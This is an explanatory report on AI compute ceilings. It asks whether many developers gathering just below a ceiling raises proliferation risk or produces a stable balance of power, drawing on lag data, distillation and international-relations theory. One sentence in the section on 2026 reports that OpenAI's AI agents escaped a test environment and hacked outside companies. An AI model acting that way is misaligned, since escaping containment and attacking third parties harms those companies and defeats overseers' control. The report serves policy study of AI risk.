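# Many AI developers just below a compute ceiling: proliferation risk or stable balance of power

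## What a compute ceiling is and why developers would gather beneath it

A compute ceiling is a rule that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model or to research more capable ones. It is usually meant to allow time for safety work before anyone builds a system that people cannot control. The ceiling stops developers who have reached it but does not at first restrict those further behind, so if they keep advancing, many could end up with similar systems just under the limit. Some people in AI policy think this would increase accidents, misuse and cheating, while others think the developers would hold each other in check.

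A compute ceiling would be stricter than existing law because it would forbid models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows developers to build general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but places extra duties on those who do.

### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little each time to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where adding one to the exponent means ten times as much compute.

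The H100, an Nvidia chip that policy papers use as a reference point, performs just under 10^15 operations a second in a standard number format. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under optimistic assumptions, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

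Regulators use compute because they can measure it. According to a United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI, only a small number of companies have enough computing power to matter, so there are few places to inspect. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

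The level of capability that a given amount of training compute indicates changes over time, because better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from each unit of compute. The draft treaty relies on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. That is an average, and a single advance can have a larger effect. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Scarce compute pushes developers to find more efficient methods. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese companies turning to algorithmic and engineering solutions because they cannot get as many advanced chips as their American rivals. One such solution is the "mixture of experts",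 a design that uses only part of a model to process each fragment of text.

Effective compute is roughly E = A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some starting year. A ceiling limits C but not A.

### Three forms of ceiling

The simplest compute ceiling is an absolute limit on how much compute any single training run can use. Under one draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article IV of the treaty sorts training runs by size.

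| Training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Post-training is further training of a model that has already been through its main run, and the draft also counts any new training of a model older than the treaty as post-training. It has a separate limit because of the models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and many of them have open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people from using those models but still possible to stop large modifications.

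The 10^24 limit is deliberately set below the state of the art of 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24) because better methods will make a run of the same size more capable. A technical body could license exceptions to this "absolute" limit for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, and could propose new thresholds, which the United States or China could veto.

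A ceiling can instead move with the largest training run. With made-up numbers, such a rule might limit each new run to twice the compute of the largest run completed a year earlier. The leader could then keep scaling up at the pace the rule sets. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule based on a model's age. Companies could let an AI model help with AI research only if it had finished training some months before, perhaps nine. The permitted models would improve as the frontier (the most capable systems in existence at a given time) advances, but would always trail it. One attraction is that the rule becomes more restrictive when progress speeds up, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the frontier.

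The remaining form caps the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean published the most concrete version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in November 2026. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability research from 64% to 19% and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. The cap they analyze is tighter, at 15%. They roughly estimate that, starting in January 2027, it would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. They say a year is most likely not enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

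A share cap depends on how capabilities work is defined, and companies will have strong reasons to stretch the definition. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They want a narrower one, partly so that companies can use what remains for safety, and would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities work than the reverse. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate the share cap about equal to the age rule or slightly better, and would ideally have both.

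### Why convergence follows

In this report, a leader is a developer or country at the frontier, and a follower is one that is behind but advancing. Without a ceiling, followers can try to keep up by copying the leader's innovations or training on the output of its models. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that these methods narrow the gap only if they help the side with less compute more. If both sides gain equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

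An absolute limit breaks that symmetry. The leader's training compute stops growing at the limit, while followers' compute keeps growing until it gets there too. Meanwhile, better methods increase the capability that any developer can get from the permitted compute. The table shows an invented case, with the ceiling set to 1, in which the follower starts with a tenth of the permitted compute and triples it each year. Efficiency also triples each year, in line with the estimate above, and both sides have the same methods.

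| Year | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Efficiency | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

This is convergence, the gathering of many developers at similar capability just under a ceiling. The last column shows that by year 3 the follower has far more than the leader had when the ceiling took effect, so the level at which developers gather keeps rising.

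Better methods also enlarge the group of developers near the ceiling. A developer that could never afford a run at the limit can reach the leader's original level after two years with a ninth of the compute. At the same rate, a little over four years after the draft treaty is signed, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would achieve what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves at signing. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem and would therefore also restrict research on AI methods, which they say is normally a bad idea.

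The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but they could fail. Followers may not get the same methods, because a leader can keep its best ideas secret and so hold an advantage in A that a limit on C does not reduce. A limit on the size of each run also does not restrict how many runs a developer may do or how many copies of the finished model it may operate, so a company with ten times the chips could be much more powerful than its rival even if its model were no better. And followers may slow down once there is less to copy. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months, yet estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, since much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms.

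Whether developers converge also depends on the form of the ceiling. If a cap limits every company to the same share of its computing power for capability research, a company with ten times the computing power still has ten times as much for that research. Followers can catch up if the cap binds only the leaders. Suppose a leader cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 15%. An unbound follower with a quarter of the leader's chips that still devotes 64% to capability research would then be using slightly more computing power for it than the leader. Under a moving limit, followers catch up only if they grow faster than the limit does.

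### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not yet call for a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks losing its place, and American policymakers fear that China would take it.

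Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the OpenAI incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for a law, including a speed limit on self-improving AI, and rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had itself delayed training.

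The open letter doesn't specify a compute ceiling, and the think tank IFP complained in its assessment of the letter that its term, "pacing", could cover many different policies. But several of the candidate policies would limit compute in some way, which raises the question of who would catch up with the leaders. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, any serious ceiling must also cover the developers who are behind.

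### The two positions

Those who fear proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, argue that each developer near the ceiling is one more organization that can make a fatal mistake, lose its model to thieves or publish the weights. If the offense-defense balance favors attack, meaning that the technology makes attacking cheaper and more effective than defending, a single bad actor is enough to cause serious harm, and having more developers makes a bad actor more likely. Any of them might also attempt breakout, a secret or sudden advance past the ceiling to gain an advantage. When everyone is just below the ceiling, a small violation could put the violator ahead of all the rest. On this view, a clear and responsible leader would be safer. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues for a commanding lead by the democracies rather than a China that is competitive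 near the frontier, and expects such a lead to help in engaging Chinese experts on safety as well.

Those who expect a stable balance start from a different danger, that one company or government gets so far ahead that nobody can refuse its demands. Convergence prevents this by producing rough parity, meaning that no actor is far enough ahead to impose its will on the others. Rivals of similar strength can watch each other and, if one attempts a breakout, respond before it becomes decisive. The time they have to do so is the response window. If it is long enough, rivals are deterred from cheating because they expect to lose more than they gain. Defenders also have systems as good as the attackers'. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes a letter in favor of open weights that Microsoft organized in July 2026. The letter does not refer to a ceiling, but it makes the related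 case that a few closed models are single points of failure, while a broad community can find and fix weaknesses.

### What "many" can count

Both positions speak of "many" developers, and the word can refer to at least four different things.

"Developers" can mean companies. Companies run the training, so their number bears most directly on accidents and on commercial pressure to cut corners. A country's computing power can be spread thinly among them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated from 2025 spending figures that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%.

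"Developers" can mean states, which sign treaties, send inspectors and threaten retaliation. International relations scholars call the number of great powers in a system its polarity. If ten American companies are at the ceiling, any of them could cause an accident, but the United States would represent them all as a single party to a treaty. The draft agreement therefore starts with an executive council of two members, the United States and China.

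Counting models gives a still larger number, because one company can train several and other people can modify a model with open weights into versions that its developer never tested. Closing the company does not remove copies already in circulation.

Users are by far the most numerous group, because a single model can serve millions of people, and they are the most relevant to misuse. A developer that runs its model only on its own machines can monitor requests and cut off accounts, but if the weights are open, each user can run the model privately and strip out its safeguards. Under a ceiling on training, the number of companies could therefore stay the same while unsupervised access to a model at the limit spread from no one to anyone with the hardware.

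## How many developers are near the frontier and how fast followers arrive

Most measurements of how fast followers catch up compare the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and test, with the best closed model, which people can use only through its developer. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the comparison also roughly shows how far China trails the United States. Estimates of the gap made in 2026 range from about three to ten months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of test.

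### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

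These figures depend on the day of the count. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Lags on release day are a fairer measure of how fast followers move, and they show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. Extrapolating is risky. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based its prediction on a similar plot, but on that day Raschka found the 93-day gap.

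The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put it at six to seven months by looking back in the same way along Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The best open model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That falls between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157 points, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 points, released in April). Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly smaller gap with its own tests in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

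The time a dangerous skill takes to spread can also differ from the lag on an index. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) counted about five months from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first closed model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools by itself, to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. GLM-5.3 still scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so a follower can acquire a dangerous skill before it catches up overall.

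Epoch AI found an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four by May 2026. But *How far behind are open models?* (2026) finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the tests they can see. If so, the private tests are the better guide, and the three-month figure understates how far behind the followers are.

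Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A ceiling would stop the leaders at the level of their internal models, so followers would have further to go than the published lags suggest.

### How many are close already

A developer two or three months behind the leader can still be ahead of most of its rivals. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October 2026. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and the newest large models from OpenAI and Google both scored 53. On Epoch AI's general index that month, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score of 169, and Google scored 166. Epoch AI had equated 8 points with about four months in May, which would put Google roughly six weeks behind. Nathan Lambert,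 who writes the newsletter Interconnects, counts four substantive providers of closed models and a much more crowded field of open ones.

Even without a ceiling, at least four companies were close together in late 2026. How much larger the group would get with one depends on how many others can afford a training run at the limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a related number, how many models will pass certain amounts of training compute by the end of 2028.

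They start from the total computing power used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They give the lower one three times the weight, a choice they call subjective. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

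Because the size of the largest run is uncertain, the simulation draws that run's share of each year's training compute at random, from 5% to 50%. At most two developers could do a run that size if the share is 50%, and at most twenty if it is 5%. The simulation then fills each size class with models until the compute runs out, and the process is repeated 1,000 times. The table gives the median results, with the range that covers 90% of the simulations in brackets.

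| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new each year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

For comparison, in April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. For 2020 to 2023, every observed count falls inside the method's simulated range, but Kumar and Manning took the method's settings from those same years, which makes this a weaker test. Their database leaves out obscure models, so the totals are too low, especially well below the frontier.

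The number of new models near the largest run hardly changes from year to year. The cumulative totals above 10^25 and 10^26 rise because those thresholds are fixed while the industry grows past them. An absolute ceiling would also be fixed, so more developers would be near it each year, while a ceiling that moved with the largest run might have about the same number near it throughout. The number of models above a fixed threshold can rise quickly. In Kumar and Manning's data, no model had passed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 by the end of 2020, but three had by 2021, eight by 2022 and 19 by 2023.

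The forecast doesn't show how many developers there would be, because it counts models and a company can release many. At an average of five each, those 81 models would come from only about 16 developers. If everyone had kept to a ceiling of 10^26, these developers would have had to build smaller models instead. Kumar and Manning also counted models in all countries, including countries where a given law would not apply.

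### Who gains when training becomes cheaper

Efficiency gains help leaders as well as followers, so they don't necessarily close the gap between them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time. Developers with the largest budgets therefore reach new capabilities first, and they usually have more advanced ones by the time smaller developers catch up.

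Followers can catch up when performance hits a ceiling, as it did in handwritten digit recognition. Classifiers were over 99% accurate by the early 2000s, so a bigger budget could improve them very little. Near a performance ceiling, the performance effect weakens while the access effect continues as before, so smaller developers keep approaching the ceiling and large ones slowly lose their lead.

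It is tempting to apply this directly to a legal ceiling on compute, but the two differ in an important way. In a longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out the relation between money and performance, which in simplified notation is

p = a(h(i))

Here i is the money spent, h converts money into operations, and a converts operations into performance p. Over time, h improves as chips get cheaper and a improves as methods get better. A performance ceiling limits p, while a compute ceiling limits the number of operations, h(i), to some amount B. The best performance permitted under a compute ceiling is then a(B), which keeps rising as methods improve.

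A compute ceiling therefore removes only part of the leader's advantage. The leader can no longer pull ahead by spending more on a single run or buying cheaper chips, but it can still do so by keeping better methods secret. Such secrecy is already common. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

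The difference between a ceiling on compute and a ceiling on performance also matters for safety. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to encounter dangerous capabilities first, and argue that society should prepare in the time before others catch up. Once performance stops improving, there are no new capabilities to prepare for, but they keep appearing under a compute ceiling. If better methods spread quickly, many developers could acquire the same dangerous capability within weeks of each other, and the warning time would depend mostly on how well the first developer kept its secrets. The draft treaty's restrictions on research into AI methods would slow this process and make a compute ceiling behave more like a ceiling on performance.

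### Distillation and the stalled leader

Followers can benefit from a leader's secrets without learning them. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a large number of outputs from a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks distillation cuts the compute needed for broad capability severalfold, though probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. Distillation does not take much text. Around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

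Smaller models learn less from distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Distilled models can also do better on popular tests than in general use. Much of a current model's reasoning ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Ho expects followers to need that training too.

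Still, followers have got far with little compute. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 less than six months later. The compute estimates are 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, about one-eleventh as much. If efficiency triples each year, gains between the two releases would explain only a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of nearly seven could come from distillation, an unusually efficient design, tuning to the tests, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5. One pair of models isn't enough to tell which, but it is a reason to doubt that compute alone determines who is near the frontier.

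Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. If a ceiling stalls the leader, others can still distill its existing models. But the closer a follower gets, the less it can learn from the leader's outputs, and it must close the remaining gap through its own research. Copying ideas also depends on someone else being ahead. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies followed within months, partly because they now knew it could work. If the leader makes fewer such breakthroughs, followers get fewer of these hints.

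This makes the published lags a poor forecast of how long catching up would take. They come from a period when followers could learn from a steady supply of better models, which is also why Lifland and colleagues expect China to need longer than its present lag to catch up with a halted United States. The leaders could lengthen that time further by withholding their best models from the public, so that followers could not learn from them.

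### A worked example

Suppose that when a ceiling takes effect, the leader is exactly at the limit and a follower has one eighth of the permitted training compute. The follower's compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of the four- to fivefold growth that Kumar and Manning cite for frontier models over the past decade. Efficiency triples each year for both, as before. The follower's compute doubles every six months and needs three doublings to reach the ceiling, so it gets there after 18 months.

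The follower matches the leader's original capability much sooner. Its effective compute grows 12-fold a year (4 × 3), so an eightfold increase takes about 10 months (12 × log 8 / log 12). In the table, the permitted compute and the starting efficiency are both set to 1.

| Month | Follower's compute | Efficiency | Follower's effective compute | Leader's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
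| 6 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

If a capability was dangerous enough to justify the ceiling, the follower has it eight months before any of its training runs reaches the ceiling. Inspectors who looked only for runs at or above the ceiling would miss this.

The results are sensitive to the assumptions, and the two dates respond to different things.

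| Assumption changed | Months to match the original capability | Months to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 |
| Follower's compute only doubles each year | 14 | 36 |
| Follower's compute does not grow | 23 | Never |
| Follower's efficiency only doubles each year | 12 | 18 |
| Distillation cuts the follower's compute needs to a third from the start | 5 | 18 |

A shortage of chips can keep a follower below the ceiling for years, but it delays the original capability much less, because much of the progress toward it comes from better methods. In the row where the follower's efficiency only doubles, both sides are at the ceiling by month 18, but the follower has only 54% of the leader's effective compute and falls further behind from then on.

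### What stays unequal

Two developers with equally capable models can differ greatly in how many copies they can run. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, published by the research organization Forethought) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If both countries had equally good models, the US could deploy about nine times as much AI, in the economy or in the military. If China used half of its computing power for research and the US used the same absolute amount, the US would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units against 0.5, where one unit is China's total computing power).

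The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore expects the American company to do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same square-root rule holds, a ninefold computing advantage in a single project would make research about three times as fast.

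Companies with more chips would still have a research advantage under a compute ceiling, which would keep developers from fully converging. According to Epoch AI, most of the computing power that AI companies use for development goes into experiments rather than final training runs. A limit on the size of each run wouldn't restrict most of those experiments, so the company with more chips could test more ideas, find better methods and get more out of the same permitted compute.

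The nine-to-one estimate needs some caution. Parrack argues that the US has room to slow down, and a large advantage in computing power is the main support for that argument. The advantage is divided among US companies that compete with each other, while China might pool its chips in a single project, an objection Parrack also considers. The advantage could also shrink if export controls on chips fail. And nine times as many copies would not always be nine times as useful. They would help a great deal with searching millions of lines of code for flaws, but much less with a task that one copy can finish in an afternoon.

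Researchers are unevenly distributed too. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho finds that the American companies still pay about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living, and suggests this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A ceiling would not equalize pay, but it might spread researchers more evenly, because those who want to work on the largest models would no longer have to join the leader.

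Customers provide developers with data as well as revenue. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by continually training their models on user feedback. The developer of an open model sees little of how people use it on their own machines. Customers may also stay with the leader out of habit or convenience. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it more trouble to switch to an equally good rival. They add that where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in financial trading, even a slight lead in performance can bring in most of the rewards.

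These inequalities matter most in competition between large organizations and offer little protection against someone who needs only one copy of a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

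## What international relations theory says about the number of powers

International relations scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether two great powers keep the peace better than several. Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued for several in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, and Kenneth Waltz argued for two the same year in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*. Anyone who expects countries or developers to hold each other in check under a compute ceiling is taking a position in this argument. But these scholars study governments that choose whether to fight, so their theories help with breakout and conflict between countries but hardly help with accidents or crime.

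Deutsch and Singer call a system stable if it is likely to keep its essential characteristics, with no single nation becoming dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. By that definition, a bloodless takeover by one country is a failure, though someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe and would accept a well-behaved leader might call it a success.

### Two powers or several

Waltz's argument, developed further in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), is mostly about mistakes. When there are only two great powers, each knows that the main danger comes from the other. It watches its rival closely, answers every gain with a buildup, and does not depend on allies who might let it down. When there are several, a government can misjudge who is strong, who will side with whom, or whose job it is to resist an aggressor. Waltz conceded that two powers tend to overreact to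 each other, but thought miscalculation was worse, because overreaction mostly leads to extra spending and small wars, while miscalculation can lead to a big war. After the Cold War, Waltz (2000) repeated that uncertainty about the strength of states multiplies as their number grows, and that the strength of coalitions is hard to estimate.

Two dominant powers can also restrain their own allies. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) gives Waltz's example of 1956, when the United States restrained Britain and France after they seized the Suez Canal. Under a ceiling run by the United States and China, each government would similarly have to restrain its own companies.

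Deutsch and Singer saw the same Cold War world as dangerous, because every dispute set the same two sides against each other. With more powers, a country's opponent on one issue is often its partner on the next, which makes lasting hatred less likely. Each country also has less attention to spare for any one rival. That slows arms races in which each side reacts to the other's latest purchase.

### The arithmetic of pairs and attention

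Among n actors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and an actor that divides its attention equally among the others gives each one 1/(n − 1) of it. With two actors, there is one pair, and each gives the other all its attention. With five, there are 10 pairs, and each rival gets a quarter of an actor's attention. With twelve, there are 66 pairs, and each rival gets about 9%.

Deutsch and Singer argue that a country may need to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves toward armed conflict. If the minimum were 10%, no pair among the twelve would reach it. Critics argue that if any pair can start a war, 66 pairs offer many more chances than one. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted pairs of alliance blocs and found that more pairs were followed by more war over the next five years.

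Which number matters more depends on how attention affects the danger within a pair. The table shows the total risk under three assumptions about this effect, with the total for a two-actor system set to 1.

| Actors | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Total risk if every pair is equally dangerous | Total risk if danger is proportional to one side's attention | Total risk if danger is proportional to both sides' attention multiplied together |
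|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 66 | 9% | 66 | 6 | 0.55 |

On these assumptions, having more actors is safer only if conflict requires the attention of both sides. An arms race fits that condition reasonably well, but a breakout does not, because one party can attempt it while the others are paying attention to something else.

Under a ceiling, actors also need to watch each other to catch cheats. If twelve actors each divide their attention equally, each one gets an eleventh of the attention of eleven rivals. That is as much scrutiny as in a two-actor system, but only if the rivals share what they find. Governments don't divide their attention equally, though. American officials worry far more about Chinese AI than about French AI, so governments might fixate on one rival nearly as much in a world with twelve developers as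 in a world with two.

In Deutsch and Singer's model, even a system of several powers destroys itself in the long run, though tightly bipolar systems are much less stable. They hoped that a move toward more powers in the 1960s would buy time to find a better basis for world order, provided that someone could slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons. That condition is a problem for anyone who uses their argument to defend convergence, because convergence under a compute ceiling would probably increase both the number of independent powers and the number that hold the most dangerous weapon.

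### Reckless allies and reluctant ones

Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder asked in 1990 why systems with several powers had failed in opposite ways. In 1914, countries followed their allies into a war that most of them had little reason to fight. Germany backed Austria-Hungary's demands on Serbia because it could not risk losing its only major ally in Europe. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would take on the burden of stopping Germany. Christensen and Snyder call the first failure chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together, and the second buck-passing.

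They explain the difference by leaders' beliefs about war. Leaders who think attackers win quickly can't risk an ally's defeat and must join in at once, while leaders who think defenders can hold out can let others fight first. Both problems could occur under a ceiling. A government that relies on one leading AI company may feel it has to protect that company after it breaks the rules. If a developer in a third country cheats, each government may prefer that another impose the sanctions and lose the trade. Which problem is more likely would depend on whether governments think AI favors attackers.

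### A single dominant power and the danger of near equality

William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with one leading power can be safer than a world with two or several. Wohlforth thought the American lead after the Cold War was so large that no rival would try to match it, and that lesser powers had less reason to compete with each other for position. Nuno Monteiro replied in 2011 that a dominant power leaves weaker countries with nobody to protect them, so they resist it or arm themselves, and the dominant power fights them. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. The two are partly talking about different wars, since Wohlforth is mostly concerned with wars between great powers and Monteiro's examples are wars in places like Iraq.

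Anthropic's case for a commanding democratic lead in AI resembles Wohlforth's argument that unipolarity is peaceful. But his argument depends on a lead so large that no rival tries to close it, and three to ten months isn't that large. If rivals think they can catch up, a lead may encourage the competition that Wohlforth expected a huge lead to prevent.

A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler made the strongest historical case against parity in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their power transition theory, the dominant country sets the rules of the international order, and a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as powerful. They compared about 20 cases of leading powers facing each other since the late nineteenth century. War broke out in half of the cases in which one power was overtaking the other, and in none of the other cases, including those of steady parity.

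So equality alone did not lead to war, even in their own data. An absolute ceiling would let followers match the leader's training compute but not exceed it, which looks like the peaceful kind of parity. But a follower could still overtake the leader by finding better methods or building more data centers to run its models. Twenty cases are also too few to settle much, especially since several of the wars were parts of the same two world wars.

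### War as a failure to bargain

James Fearon changed the terms of the debate in 1995 by asking why countries fight at all when war is costly for both sides. Suppose that A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Neither prefers war to a settlement that gives A a share x, as long as

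p − a ≤ x ≤ p + b

The width of this range is a + b, whatever the value of p, so two equally strong powers have as much room to settle as a strong power and a weak one.

Fearon therefore thinks the distribution of power doesn't explain war, and something else must stop the two sides from finding the settlement. One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. Another is that power may shift, and a country can't bind itself to keep today's promises once it is stronger. A third is that the two sides may be unable to divide the prize, but Fearon thought this less important because they can usually compensate each other.

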